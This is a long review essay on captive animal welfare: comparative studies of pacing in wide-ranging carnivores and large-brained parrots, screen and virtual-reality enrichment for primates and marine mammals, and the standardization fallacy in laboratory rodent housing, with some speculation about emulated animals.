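An animal's species probably affects both how much novelty it needs and how well it copes with captivity in general. Brown bears and polar bears are close relatives, yet pacing is rare in captive brown bears and common in captive polar bears. Some carnivores lose few of their young in zoos, while others lose more than half. Experiments can't easily explain such differences, because researchers can't change a species' natural way of life. Instead, they look for natural traits that the struggling species share. The best candidates are a roaming way of life in carnivores and a large brain in parrots.

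### The comparative method

The comparative method treats each species as one data point. To find out whether wide-ranging species pace more, researchers collect observations of pacing from many zoos and take a typical value for each species, so that forty tigers count no more than five lynxes. They then look up each species' annual home range, the area an individual uses over a year in the wild. Finally, they fit a line relating pacing to home range and calculate R², the share of the variation in pacing between species that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

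Ordinary regression would treat lions, tigers and leopards as three independent pieces of evidence, although they are alike partly because they share an ancestor. *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes* (Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by comparing relatives, testing whether the sister species with the larger range also paces more. Each fork in the family tree provides one difference in range size and one in pacing, and the regression uses these differences instead of the original values. Newer studies keep the original values but allow for close relatives to deviate from the regression line in similar ways.

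### Carnivores with large ranges

Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason published the first such study of captive welfare in 2003. Milius reported in Science News that year that the survey drew on research from about 40 zoos, and called it controversial. Across 33 carnivore species, those that travelled further each day in the wild, or were both large and wide-ranging, spent more time on stereotypic behaviour in captivity. Infant mortality was also higher in species with long daily journeys, large ranges or territories to defend.

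No measure of hunting or feeding predicted either problem. This was unexpected, because pacing peaks before meals, which had led many people to take it for frustrated hunting. Lack of space looked like a better explanation. Scientific American reported that a polar bear's enclosure is typically one millionth the size of its minimum home range.

Kroshko and colleagues repeated the analysis with more animals and stricter rules. They had at least five stereotypic individuals for each of 23 species, and the typical share of time these animals spent on stereotypic behaviour ranged from under 1 per cent to about 55 per cent. Range size again predicted route-tracing (following a fixed path, as in pacing or circling), but it no longer predicted infant deaths, even though the records covered more than 25,000 births. They could not tell whether the original link with infant deaths was a false positive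 or their own analysis had missed a real effect.

The researchers also hoped to learn why ranging matters. If animals pace because they miss roaming, the effect should be strongest in those caught as adults, because they have roamed. If confinement instead impairs a roaming animal's brain as it develops, the effect should be strongest in animals born in captivity. But the researchers could establish the origin of only about 15 per cent of the animals, so they abandoned the test.

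### Twelve possible explanations

Mason says in the University of Guelph's *Enhancing Animal Welfare in Captivity* (2024) that range size first seemed to explain why some species fare worse in captivity, but later studies "suggested it's not that simple". Species with large ranges also tend to share many other traits, such as large bodies and sparse populations, and any of these could be the real cause.

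In *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of a large range from those of 12 traits that might accompany it. They had data on 456 route-tracing animals from 27 species, and on 13,518 zoo births in 42 species, for which they calculated how many young died within a year.

One of the 12 was an itinerant lifestyle, in which an animal moves between parts of a large range over the year and uses a small part each day. To measure it, Bandeli and colleagues treated each species' range as a circle of area *A*. The radius of the circle is √(A/π), so its circumference is 2π√(A/π), which simplifies to 2√(πA). They took the circumference as a minimum estimate of the distance an animal travels in a year, and divided the distance it travels in a day, *D*, by that figure:

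DD:AD = D / (2√(πA))

A low ratio means an itinerant animal. *Effects of reduced mobility on trabecular bone density in captive big cats* gives figures that show how the ratio behaves. A cheetah travels 4 km a day and has a range of 50 to 130 square km. The circumference is about 25 km for the smaller range and 40 km for the larger, so the ratio lies between 0.16 and 0.10. A jaguar travels 11 km a day in a range of up to 54 square km, whose circumference is about 26 km, so its ratio is at least 0.42. The cheetah is the more itinerant of the two, although the jaguar walks almost three times as far each day. (Bandeli and colleagues used their own medians, which may differ from these.)

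"Annual distance" is a misleading name for the circumference of the range. A jaguar that walks 11 km every day covers about 4,000 km in a year, while the circumference is only 26 km. The ratio is better understood as daily travel relative to range size. The red fox's ratio is 1.17, so it walks further in a day than the circumference of its range, while the wolf's ratio is 0.08.

Bandeli and colleagues also give the giant panda a very low ratio, 0.04, but their worked figures contain an error. They print a circumference of 2.83 km for its range of 7.6 square km, but the formula gives about 9.8 km. The main analyses did not include the panda, so its ratio did not affect them.

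For route-tracing, the 12 traits fared as follows:

| Natural trait | Result |
|---|---|
| Energy needs of the whole group; carnivorous diet; share of the diet that is hunted; size of the hippocampus | No link with range size |
| Distance travelled each day; productivity of the habitat | Linked with range size, but did not predict route-tracing |
| Territoriality | Too few non-territorial species to test |
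| Body mass; energy needs of an individual; population density | Predicted route-tracing at least weakly, but not once range size was in the model |
| Risk from predators | Predicted less route-tracing, but not once the ratio was in the model |
| Ratio of daily to annual distance | Predicted route-tracing even with range size in the model |

Hunting cannot explain why range size predicts pacing, because it is not linked to range size. Bandeli and colleagues did not test directly whether hunting predicts pacing. Kroshko and colleagues had already done so, and found that how carnivorous a species is did not predict its pacing.

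Range size alone explained 18 per cent of the variation in route-tracing, and the ratio alone explained 63 per cent. With both in the model, range size still seemed to have some effect, but this disappeared when Bandeli and colleagues left out the polar bear. The ratio still explained 44 per cent of the variation without that species.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. The ratio was the only trait that predicted them, and it explained 13 per cent of the variation. Without the polar bear, the effect was only borderline significant on a one-sided test. Individual species can still differ sharply. Under 26 per cent of red fox cubs die in their first year in zoos, against 39 to 76 per cent in the wild. About 52 per cent of polar bear cubs die in zoos, which seems to be more than the 45 per cent estimated for the wild.

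### What the ratio may be measuring

Since the ratio is built from daily distance and range size, it is odd that it does so much better than either. On a logarithmic scale the formula becomes

log(DD:AD) = log D − ½ log A − a constant

A low ratio can therefore come from a large range or from short daily journeys. Daily distance alone predicted nothing, so the ratio's predictive power presumably comes from combining distance with range size. Among species with ranges of similar size, those that walk less each day would then pace more. Kroshko and colleagues found a hint of this in 2016 when they controlled for range size. The effect of daily distance was the opposite of what they expected, though it was not significant. Together, these results are good evidence against the idea that wide-ranging carnivores pace because they need the exercise.

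It is weaker evidence that they pace because they need to relocate, since the ratio does not count moves. An animal that drifts slowly and evenly across its range could have the same ratio as one that spends a month in each of twelve valleys. Bandeli and colleagues suggest measuring relocation more directly, for example by how many dens an animal uses in a year or how long it stays in one place.

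The percentages also deserve some caution. The figure for range size comes from 23 species and the figure for the ratio from 19, and choosing the best of several predictors tends to overstate its predictive power. The carnivore studies share authors and much of their data, so they do not independently confirm one another. Many of the observations are also old, with the median study in Kroshko and colleagues' database dating from 1997.

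New species would provide a better test. Bandeli and colleagues predict that coyotes, with a ratio of 0.86, should do well in captivity and that wolves should pace more. Kroshko and colleagues had suggested the opposite for coyotes, having found that species that chase prey over long distances pace more. Mellor and Mason (2023), in *Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing*, point out that this finding came from only five species and that later work did not replicate it.

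Animals with a high ratio can still fare poorly in some cages. American mink have a fairly high ratio of 0.36, and Bandeli and colleagues suggest that a sedentary nature helps explain why farmers can breed them. Yet the males raised in plain cages for the mating experiment were highly stereotypic.

### Would more space help?

Bandeli and colleagues conclude that extra space as such, running wheels and opportunities to hunt or forage will not solve the root problem. They think roaming carnivores may instead lack one or more of three things, and they offer these as hypotheses:

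- **Control.** A roaming animal keeps deciding whether to leave, which way to go and where to settle, and pacing could be a frustrated attempt to relocate. Zoos could link several enclosures, provide several dens, or let animals operate their own showers and heating.
- **Novelty.** Each move brings unfamiliar surroundings. Zoos could rotate animals between enclosures or let exhibits change with the seasons.
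- **Cognitive challenge.** The animal has to remember where and when food appears and find its way there. Zoos could offer puzzles, training or mazes.

The proposals are plausible, and the experiments on control and boredom give some independent support to the first two. Rejecting extra space is harder to justify, because the study compared species by their natural ranges and did not test the effect of enlarging an enclosure. Foraging enrichment can still help, since Bandeli and colleagues cite analyses in which it reduced route-tracing by about half.

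Veasey (2020), in *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?*, reaches a similar view by a different method. Twelve panellists scored the behaviours and mental activities of Amur tigers, the widest-ranging cats, on criteria such as how much each contributes to survival and how motivated tigers are to perform it. Veasey proposes that small enclosures do harm mainly because they offer fewer cognitive opportunities. This is informed opinion, and Veasey regrets that the panel had so few experts on wild tigers. Veasey also cites studies in which signs of poor welfare in captive tigers did vary with enclosure size.

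Larger enclosures usually contain more to explore and more places to choose between, so it is hard to separate the effects of space from those of its contents in a zoo. Zoo enclosures also cover only a tiny part of the range of possible sizes. If a polar bear's enclosure is a millionth the size of its natural range, doubling it gives the bear two millionths. If that didn't improve the bear's welfare, we would still know little about the effect of a thousand square kilometres.

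### Parrots with large brains

Intelligence could make captivity harder or easier. A clever animal may suffer more from monotony. But large-brained birds cope well when people move them to new places or build over their habitat, so they might adapt to cages too.

Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues (2021), in *Nature calls*, tested both possibilities in parrots. They surveyed owners online about 1,378 pet birds of 50 species and took hatching rates for 115 species from a 1991 census of private breeders in the United States. They used brain volume, adjusted for body mass, as a proxy for intelligence.

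Species with relatively large brains were more prone to both whole-body stereotypic movements, such as pacing, and oral ones, such as biting the bars. After the model allowed for other traits, relative brain size explained 19% of the remaining variation in whole-body movements and 26% in oral ones (partial R² = 0.19 and 0.26). Neither result depended on any single species.

Bird species that naturally eat foods needing a lot of handling, such as tree seeds, nuts and insects, were more prone to feather-plucking and similar damage (partial R² 0.16), while brain size did not predict it. The birds may redirect the movements they would use on a nut to their own feathers, or processed food may lack something they need.

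Brain size did not predict hatching rates either. Mellor and colleagues suspect that they missed a real effect, because inbreeding, artificial incubation and a shortage of suitable mates also influence breeding. They think smaller-brained species are more likely to adjust better to captivity than to be equally stressed but become inactive instead of stereotypic. They may be right, but the hatching data do not support this.

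It is also uncertain whether intelligence matters. Another common measure of intelligence, the number of new feeding techniques reported in wild birds of each species, predicted none of the problems. In carnivores, Kroshko and colleagues found no significant link between brain size and stereotypic behaviour. If large-brained parrots do lack something in captivity, nobody has yet established what it is, though Mellor and colleagues suggest exploration, learning and agency.

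### Hoofed animals and primates

In 2022 Lewis and colleagues compared 38 species of ungulates, hoofed mammals such as giraffes, horses and pigs. Unlike most such studies, theirs considered how individual animals were housed and fed as well as the traits of their species. According to Mellor and Mason's commentary, stereotypic behaviour was more common in species that naturally browse on leaves and other plants than in those that graze on grass, and in individuals that received processed feed or separate meals. Natural ranging had no discernible effect. Promiscuous species were also more prone to stereotypic behaviour, but because of gaps in the data, Lewis and colleagues could not check whether diet explained this.

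In a preliminary analysis, Mellor and Mason found that zoo animals from the seven ungulate species with reported stereotypic behaviour lived for a smaller fraction of their species' maximum lifespan than those from the 14 species without it. This makes it less likely that the behaviour is a harmless quirk of certain species, though the figures for many of the species came from few individuals.

Kroshko and colleagues cite a 2013 study of zoo primates in which species that travel further each day in the wild tended to pace more, regardless of range size. In carnivores, by contrast, daily travel did not explain pacing after controlling for range size.

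| Group | Natural traits that predicted problems | Traits that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Carnivores | Itinerant lifestyle | Carnivorous diet, brain size |
| Ungulates | Browsing, promiscuous mating | Ranging, group size |
| Primates | Long daily travel (pacing), large groups (hair-plucking) | – |
| Parrots | Large brain (whole-body and oral stereotypy), food that needs handling (feather damage) | Ranging, group size |

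In 2023, Mellor and Mason listed brain size as untested in primates and ungulates. The comparisons therefore do not support a general rule that clever or roaming animals fare worse in captivity. They suggest that keepers should find out what a particular kind of animal spends its life doing before deciding what its enclosure lacks. Only an experiment could then show whether adding what is missing helps.

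### Space without walls

A program can generate new ground as fast as an animal walks, so space is one of the easiest things to give an emulated animal. If an emulated polar bear has a mind and the needs of a real one, we can infer from the carnivore research that endless identical snow might do little for it, because it would have no reason to go one way instead of another.

An operator could do better by building a few distinct regions, with several den sites and food that moves between the regions over the seasons. The bear could then stay or leave, and could learn something either way. This would provide control, novelty and challenge together, which is sensible while nobody knows which of them matters.

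Emulation would also make it possible to separate them. An operator could start four copies of the bear from the same saved state. The first would live in a small region, and the second in a much larger one with nothing added. The third could move between several regions whenever it chose. The fourth would be yoked to the third, so that the program moved it to a new region whenever the third moved. If the second copy paced as much as the first, space alone would not have helped. If the third paced less than the fourth, the decision to move would matter as well as the change of scene.

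Some animals may need much less land. A red fox can walk further in a day than the length of its range's boundary, so an emulated fox might do well in a small territory, provided it was detailed enough to be worth patrolling every night. None of the four groups compared includes rodents, so the comparisons offer no similar guidance for an emulated mouse.

Bandeli and colleagues suggest that zoos might stop keeping some of the species that struggle most and focus on those more likely to thrive. Someone planning an emulation could choose, before scanning a brain, a species whose needs the available software can meet.

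## Living animals in screen-based and virtual environments

Nobody has kept an animal wholly in a virtual environment, so there is no direct evidence on whether one could live well there. The nearest evidence comes from captive animals that use a screen for part of the day. Several experiments suggest that screens can improve welfare, but most of these experiments also gave the animals food, so it is hard to tell how much the virtual part contributed.

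### Monkeys with joysticks

In the 1980s NASA and its partners were planning to send rhesus monkeys into orbit and needed a way to look after the animals' psychological wellbeing. Duane Rumbaugh, a psychologist at Georgia State University, proposed simple computer games, which the apes at his research centre already chose to play even when they had other things to do. *The Four Cs of Psychological Wellbeing* (Washburn, 2015) reviews the three decades of work that followed.

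The centre's monkeys were nearly all male and usually lived alone, in cages where they could see and hear one another. Each had its own computer and could steer a cursor with a joystick at any hour. They received a fruit-flavoured pellet for a correct response, but got enough food each day whether or not they played.

The researchers filmed each monkey at unpredictable times and scored its welfare as the percentage of observations without signs of distress, such as pacing, self-injury or distress calls. When the monkeys had toys but no computer, they paced, rocked or performed other stereotypies in 20 per cent of observations. A computer raised the welfare score by about 15 per cent, and a compatible cage mate raised it by about 20 per cent. Moving a monkey to a room without other monkeys lowered the score by more than 30 per cent, though a computer reduced the harm.

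A monkey can't easily pace while holding a joystick, so the computer may have reduced pacing just by keeping the monkeys busy. Washburn also acknowledges that the score misses changes in mood too slight to affect behaviour. Hormone levels are a useful check. *Effects of freely accessible computerized test systems on the spontaneous behaviors* reports that Guinea baboons with free access to test computers performed fewer stereotypies and had less cortisol in their saliva.

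Food explains much of the monkeys' enthusiasm, but apparently not all of it. When they could either work for pellets or get them free but lose the games for five minutes, they chose to work. When the researchers disconnected the pellet dispensers, the monkeys became frustrated and stopped playing. They eventually started again without reward, though they no longer completed thousands of trials a day.

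The monkeys also kept playing for years, whereas they lost interest in a food-filled toy as soon as it was empty. Washburn describes the computer as a foraging device that refills itself after every trial. The researchers regularly added new games, so the monkeys had some novelty as well as a steady source of food.

Screens that the monkeys could only watch helped them much less. In the centre's experience, television, films, music and pictures on the walls had little effect on most monkeys. Visitors had expected music, television and pictures to make the monkeys much happier. The result resembles that for the Berkeley rats that could only watch an enriched environment, although Washburn's ratings are a summary of experience, given without numbers.

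### Other screens for monkeys and apes

Mota-Rojas, Whittaker and colleagues (2025), in *The enriched mind*, review a wider range of screens. Their examples show how much the results depend on the animals and on what researchers measure:

| Screen | Animals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of people, chimpanzees and other animals | 10 chimpanzees | No change in behaviour, and interest faded |
| Online videos of macaques, people and animation | 10 Japanese macaques | Abnormal behaviour in monkeys living alone fell from a frequency of about 22 to 12 |
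| Videos that started when an animal entered a tunnel | White-faced sakis | Scratching, a sign of stress, fell by 60 per cent |
| Drawing application on a tablet | 8 chimpanzees | Picking at their own bodies fell from 5.1 to 1.9 times in ten minutes |
| Film of a forest that responded to movement | 6 chimpanzees | They played with it, especially the young ones |
| Touchscreen | 12 Japanese macaques in a zoo | Aggression rose, but stayed below 0.02 events a minute |

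The results for macaques living alone suggest that even a screen that can only be watched may help an animal that has little else. Chimpanzees living alone also watched videos far more than those in groups did. The drawing experiment, unlike most of the others, compared the virtual activity with a real one, since the same chimpanzees also painted on paper. Painting on paper reduced self-picking to 1.4 times in ten minutes, so the virtual version was no better than the real one.

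Screens can also cause frustration. Mota-Rojas and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory chimpanzees direct more behaviour at their own bodies after repeated errors in a task. Washburn reports that monkeys seemed distressed when a joystick broke or a dispenser jammed.

Many animals aren't interested in computerised enrichment. *Using multiple joystick systems in computerised enrichment for captive orangutans* reports that the computers were effective overall, but that only a few orangutans were highly interested. Webber, Cobb and Coe (2022), in *Welfare Through Competence*, note that animals have often ignored, feared or destroyed new devices, and that some devices fell out of use after a successful start. Sun bears, however, prefer computerised enrichment to other kinds, according to *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction*.

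### Sea lions, seals and dolphins

The US Navy keeps sea lions in floating pens and has built them a video game system. *The Introduction of a Novel Computerized Apparatus to California Sea Lions* shows that three adult males could learn to use it, but not whether it improved their welfare. Winship, McClain and colleagues (2024) looked for effects on welfare in *Health and Welfare Benefits of Computerized Cognitive Enrichment in California Sea Lions*. After the games began, the sea lions were clinically ill on fewer days and ate more of the food offered in their training sessions, which the researchers used as a measure of participation.

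Illness is a more important outcome than time spent playing, and keeping a sea lion busy isn't enough to reduce it. But other changes in the animals' care or surroundings over the same period could also have made them healthier.

Kekoa, a Hawaiian monk seal, uses a version of the same system, pressing four arcade buttons with his muzzle. His games include mazes, chases and a three-dimensional navigation task. *Computerized Cognitive Enrichment as a Conservation Engagement Tool* reports that he sometimes kept playing after refusing the food he had earned, but this is based on his keepers' recollections rather than analysed data.

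Evidence on dolphins and screens is thinner. One young dolphin at the National Aquarium in the United States began tapping moving fish on a touchscreen without any training, which shows interest but not a benefit. *Cognitive Foraging Enrichment (but Not Non-Cognitive Enrichment) Improved Several Longer-Term Welfare Indicators* (Clegg, Domingues and colleagues, 2023) measured welfare in 11 dolphins over eight weeks. In some weeks the dolphins had devices that made them solve problems for food, and in others they had simpler devices. They performed less stereotypic behaviour in the weeks with problems to solve. This supports challenge as enrichment, but it is little evidence on whether the challenge can be virtual.

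### Chimpanzees in a virtual park

Most of these games are two-dimensional. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) navigate to find hidden fruit in a virtual environment*, Allritz, Call and colleagues (2022) gave six zoo chimpanzees a three-dimensional walled park to explore, 100 virtual metres on each side, with trees, rocks, two hills and a lake. The chimpanzees saw the park from the viewpoint of an invisible avatar, which walked to wherever they touched the screen, with the sound of footsteps. When the avatar reached a virtual grape, an experimenter gave the chimpanzee a real one.

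The fruit lay under one particular tree. At first the chimpanzees started close to it, facing it. Later they started further away, facing other directions or in parts of the park they had rarely visited. All six learned to look for the tree and walk to it. The researchers measured how direct their routes were:

Linearity = length of the shortest route / length of the route taken

The score is the straight-line distance to the tree divided by the distance walked, so a chimpanzee that walks 80 metres to a tree 60 metres away scores 0.75. When the fruit was visible from the start, the chimpanzees' median scores were 0.99 to 1. When they could see only the tree, the medians ranged from 0.58 to 0.88. In another study, wild chimpanzees heading for food they could not see averaged 0.85 in areas away from familiar trails.

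Allritz and colleagues then hid the fruit behind a hill in another part of the park. The chimpanzees found it in 33 of 72 trials without a hint, and improved with practice. Only one chimpanzee, a male called Alex, repeatedly turned towards the new place as soon as he could see that the old one was empty. Several others walked to the old tree first and looked around from there.

The experiment shows that chimpanzees can learn their way around a virtual place and use its landmarks. The researchers did not measure stereotypy, stress or mood, so their suggestion that such games could greatly benefit captive chimpanzees is still a hypothesis. They also did not test whether the chimpanzees would explore the park without fruit. Each chimpanzee spent at most 22.5 minutes a day in the park, in up to nine trials of 150 seconds.

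*Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* reports that chimpanzees distinguish a moving animal on a screen from a shape that moves by itself. An emulated chimpanzee might therefore treat a virtual animal as another individual, but this finding does not show whether it would find the animal good company.

### What virtual reality does to a rat's brain

An animal can find its way through a virtual environment while its brain responds to it abnormally. The best evidence comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

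In a common kind of virtual reality for rats, a harness holds the rat on top of a large ball. When the rat runs, the ball turns and the projected scene moves. The rat sees movement and feels its legs running, but its body stays in place, so its inner ear, which detects turning and acceleration, does not register the movement it sees.

Ravassard, Kees and colleagues (2013), in *Multisensory Control of Hippocampal Spatiotemporal Selectivity*, compared rats on a real track and a virtual one. About 45 per cent of the recorded hippocampal cells were active on the real track, but only 20 per cent on the virtual one. The cells active on the virtual track still fired mainly on particular stretches of it. Among cells that fired whichever way the rat was running, firing tended to depend on the rat's position on the real track but on the distance it had run on the virtual one. The theta rhythm, a regular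 wave of activity in the hippocampus, was slower on the virtual track and did not speed up when the rat did.

The disruption was greater when rats could roam in two dimensions. In *Impaired spatial selectivity and intact phase precession in two-dimensional virtual reality*, Aghajan, Acharya and colleagues (2015) found that hippocampal cells became much less selective for place, though the fine timing of their firing was largely normal. Visual cues were apparently enough to organise the timing but not to produce a reliable map of the space.

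Aronov and Tank (2014), in *Engagement of Neural Circuits Underlying 2D Spatial Navigation in a Rodent Virtual Reality System*, used different equipment that let rats turn their bodies as they walked on the ball. The rats' place cells then fired much as they do in real surroundings. This suggests that real turning was an important part of what the fixed rats lacked, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

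Letting mice turn did not fully restore normal brain activity. Chen, King and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice*, used a system in which mice could rotate their heads horizontally, so they could feel themselves turn but not move forward. The place cells worked, but each responded to a broader area than in a real arena, and the theta rhythm sped up less as the mice ran faster.

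*MouseGoggles* (Isaacson, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent visual improvement, a headset that fills most of a mouse's field of view. Mice often jumped the first time a dark shape loomed at them in the headset, but not when they saw one on a conventional projected display. An animal can therefore use a display to navigate without reacting to everything on it as if it were real.

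Primates may depend on different signals than rats do. In *Gaze-informed, task-situated representation of space in primate hippocampus during virtual navigation*, two macaques used a joystick to find a reward in a star-shaped maze with new landmarks every day. Activity in the hippocampus reflected where they looked and what they were doing in the task, so accurate eye movements may matter more for a monkey than for a rat.

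None of these experiments measured whether virtual reality was pleasant or unpleasant, but they suggest that an emulated rat should receive matching information about its movement from all its senses. If it sees itself turning, its virtual inner ear should signal the same turn at the same moment. The nerve from a real inner ear fires steadily even when the head is still, so an emulation that received no signal from the inner ear might be more like an animal with a damaged ear than one standing still.

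### A screen in a cage and a simulated world

A living animal in front of a screen still has its body and its cage. The Leipzig chimpanzees ate real fruit and could walk away from the virtual park. *Chimpanzees utilize video as reference in a spatiotemporally distant search* reports that chimpanzees can use a video to find food in a real container nearby. The screen is one part of a living animal's surroundings, whereas an emulated animal usually has only its virtual environment.

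Washburn concludes that captive primates need comfort, companionship, challenge and control. The computer supplied challenge and control but had little effect on comfort, and companionship came from other monkeys. Software would have to supply all four for an emulation. A virtual grape would have to have a taste and reduce hunger. No experiment with living animals has had to simulate these effects, because the experimenter could always provide a real grape.

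Neither the successes nor the failures with screens show whether a wholly virtual life would be good enough. A monkey may ignore television because the picture is flat, has no smell and does not respond to anything the monkey does. An emulated monkey would not be looking at a screen, and its environment could in principle send consistent signals to all its senses.

Researchers could use place cells to check whether those signals are good enough. They could record from a rat in a real arena, then put its emulation in a virtual copy of the arena. If far fewer of the emulation's place cells became active, either the virtual arena would be missing something or the brain model would be faulty. Repeating the test with a better simulated inner ear could help to tell which. But researchers often record normal place cell activity from rats in bare boxes, so an emulation could pass this test in a barren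 environment.

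## Uniform research housing and the standardization fallacy

Enriched cages do not seem to make experimental results more variable, and making conditions more uniform can make results harder to reproduce elsewhere. It is less clear that better housing improves the data. Researchers often defend bare cages by arguing that if every cage is the same and contains very little, the animals will be more alike and experiments will need fewer of them.

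### The case for uniform cages

Cost, convenience and hygiene all favour bare cages, as Bailoo and colleagues point out, but the main scientific argument concerns sample size. A common rule for comparing two groups is

n ≈ 16 × (SD / difference)²

Here *n* is the number of animals per group, *SD* is the standard deviation (the typical spread among animals treated alike), and *difference* is the effect the researchers want to detect. With *n* animals per group, they have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If a drug changes a score by 10 points and the standard deviation is 20, the experiment needs 64 mice per group. If uniform conditions halve the standard deviation, it needs about 16 per group, or 96 fewer mice across the two groups.

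*Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* gives two further reasons for standardization: it prevents confounding, which would occur if the treated mice happened to have warmer cages, and it helps laboratories compare results. Some evidence supports the second benefit. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* cites a study of drug effects in mice in which results differed much less between laboratories when they shared a protocol than when each used its own.

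Standardization does not require bare cages, because a hundred cages with the same nest and tunnel are as uniform as a hundred empty ones. Anyone defending bare cages on grounds of uniformity must make a further claim, such as that mice use enrichment in different ways and so become less alike.

### The standardization fallacy

In 2000 the animal welfare scientist Hanno Würbel gave the name "standardization fallacy" to the mistaken belief that making experimental conditions more uniform makes results more reproducible elsewhere. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, set out the reasoning, which has five steps:

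1. Most biological traits depend partly on the environment, so a treatment can have different effects in different conditions.
2. Laboratories differ in ways that nobody can fully remove, such as the experimenter and the layout of the rooms.
3. Standardization makes conditions within a laboratory more alike but leaves many of these differences between laboratories.
4. Each laboratory therefore measures the effect precisely, but only for its own narrow conditions.
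5. Another laboratory may measure a different effect just as precisely.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The conclusion matters more when treatments interact strongly with conditions. If a drug works equally well in all conditions, standardization reduces the number of animals needed and does no harm.

Suppose instead that a drug reduces anxiety only in mice from barren cages. The table gives the average number of seconds that mice spend on the exposed arms of a maze.

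| Housing | Without the drug | With the drug | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barren | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Furnished | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Laboratory A uses only barren cages and laboratory B only furnished ones. Each gives the drug to 16 mice and leaves 16 untreated, and the standard deviation within each group is 5 seconds. The standard error of the effect is 5 × √(1/16 + 1/16), or about 1.8 seconds, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 3.6 seconds either side of the estimate. Typically, A will report an effect between 6.4 and 13.6 seconds, and B an effect between −3.6 and 3.6. Both are right about their own mice, but their results conflict. Using more mice would narrow the intervals and make the conflict look worse.

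If laboratory B switched to barren cages, the two laboratories would get the same result, but neither would discover that the drug does nothing for mice in furnished cages. Results can therefore be reproducible without holding under other conditions.

The laboratories could instead keep half of each group in each kind of cage. Both would then find an average effect of about 5 seconds and could see that it came entirely from the barren cages. The average would be as precise as before, with no extra mice, as long as they compared treated and untreated mice within each kind of housing (called blocking). The standard error of the difference between the effects in the two kinds of cage would be twice that of the average, about 3.5 seconds. The laboratories would probably still detect a difference of 10 seconds, but they would need many more mice to detect a smaller one.

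### Does enrichment make results more variable?

In *Cage enrichment and mouse behaviour*, Wolfer, Litvin and Morf (2004) tested whether enrichment disrupts standardization, as had been feared. Their team housed 432 female mice from two inbred strains and a cross between them in either small barren cages or large enriched ones. Three laboratories each ran the experiment three times, using four common behavioural tests.

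*Environmental enrichment does not disrupt standardization* (Würbel, 2005) reports that differences among mice of the same strain, in the same housing and laboratory, made up 60 per cent of the total variation on average. Enrichment did not change this share on any of the representative measures except the number of droppings in one maze. It also did not make the differences between strains less consistent between laboratories. Enriched mice explored more and behaved less anxiously, so the housing changed their average behaviour but not how much they varied.

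The researchers tested only female mice, so they could not say whether the result applied to males, which sometimes fight more in enriched cages. Bailoo and colleagues obtained a similar result with four grades of cage, but they also tested only females.

### Does deliberate variation help?

In 1999 John Crabbe and colleagues tested several strains of mice in three laboratories, using standardized care and procedures. According to *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories*, the laboratory affected six of the eight outcomes, and for five of them the differences between strains varied with the laboratory. This shows that standardization does not remove the differences between laboratories, but the study cannot show whether standardization made them worse, because it had no less standardized version to compare.

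Würbel's team made that comparison in 2009 by rearranging the data from the 432 mice into virtual experiments. Some used mice from one set of conditions, while others mixed mice from different conditions. Katsnelson's *Are lab standards harmful?* quotes Würbel as saying that the standardized versions gave "almost 10 times as many false positives".

Critics objected that the analysis was retrospective and that varying conditions might be impractical. Richter, Garner, Auer and their colleagues responded in 2010 with a new study of four replicate experiments. Varying just two factors made the results almost perfectly reproducible across experiments.

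The 2011 study was a harder test because it used six real laboratories. Each tested 64 female mice from two strains. In the standardized half of the experiment, all the mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting material. In the varied half, they were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or things to climb. The researchers compared the strains on 29 measures of behaviour.

Strain differences were slightly more consistent between laboratories in the varied half, but the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was no longer significant after adjusting for the cages' positions on the rack (p = 0.076). The laboratories still disagreed substantially in both halves. On one measure of caution in a raised maze, DBA/2 mice scored higher than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen but lower in Munich. Richter and colleagues concluded that their variations were too weak to match the differences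 between laboratories.

There is stronger evidence for using several laboratories. In 2018 Bernhard Voelkl and colleagues ran simulations based on 440 animal studies of treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. They calculated how often an experiment's confidence interval would contain the overall effect across the pooled studies. Dividing the same number of animals among two to four laboratories raised that rate by up to 42 percentage points. *Reproducibility of animal research in light of biological variation* (2020) argues that biological variation is not random noise and that researchers should deliberately include it.

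A single laboratory has a harder time getting the same benefit by varying its own conditions. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* found that testing mice at different times of day improved reproducibility. But *Systematic heterogenisation to improve reproducibility in animal studies* (Suman and Lino de Oliveira, 2022) discusses an experiment that found no improvement when three people tested the mice instead of one. A 2024 experiment led by Ivana Jaric also found no improvement from using mice from several breeding sites. The fallacy is real, but nobody has found a simple and reliable remedy that works within a single laboratory.

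### Housing, illness and death

Bare cages could also distort results by making animals ill. Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022), in *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*, combined 214 studies of 6,495 mice and rats. For experimentally induced illnesses, they measured the difference in severity between conventional and enriched housing in standard deviations, with a positive figure meaning that animals in conventional housing were worse off.

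| Condition | Standardized difference |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.71 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.72 |
| Stroke | 0.87 |
| Signs of anxiety | 0.91 |
| Signs of depression | 1.24 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Animals in conventional cages also died sooner. In 38 studies the hazard ratio was 1.48, meaning that at any given time an animal still alive in conventional housing had a 48 per cent higher risk of dying than one in enriched housing. In the 15 studies that allowed the calculation, median survival was about 9 per cent shorter in conventional housing.

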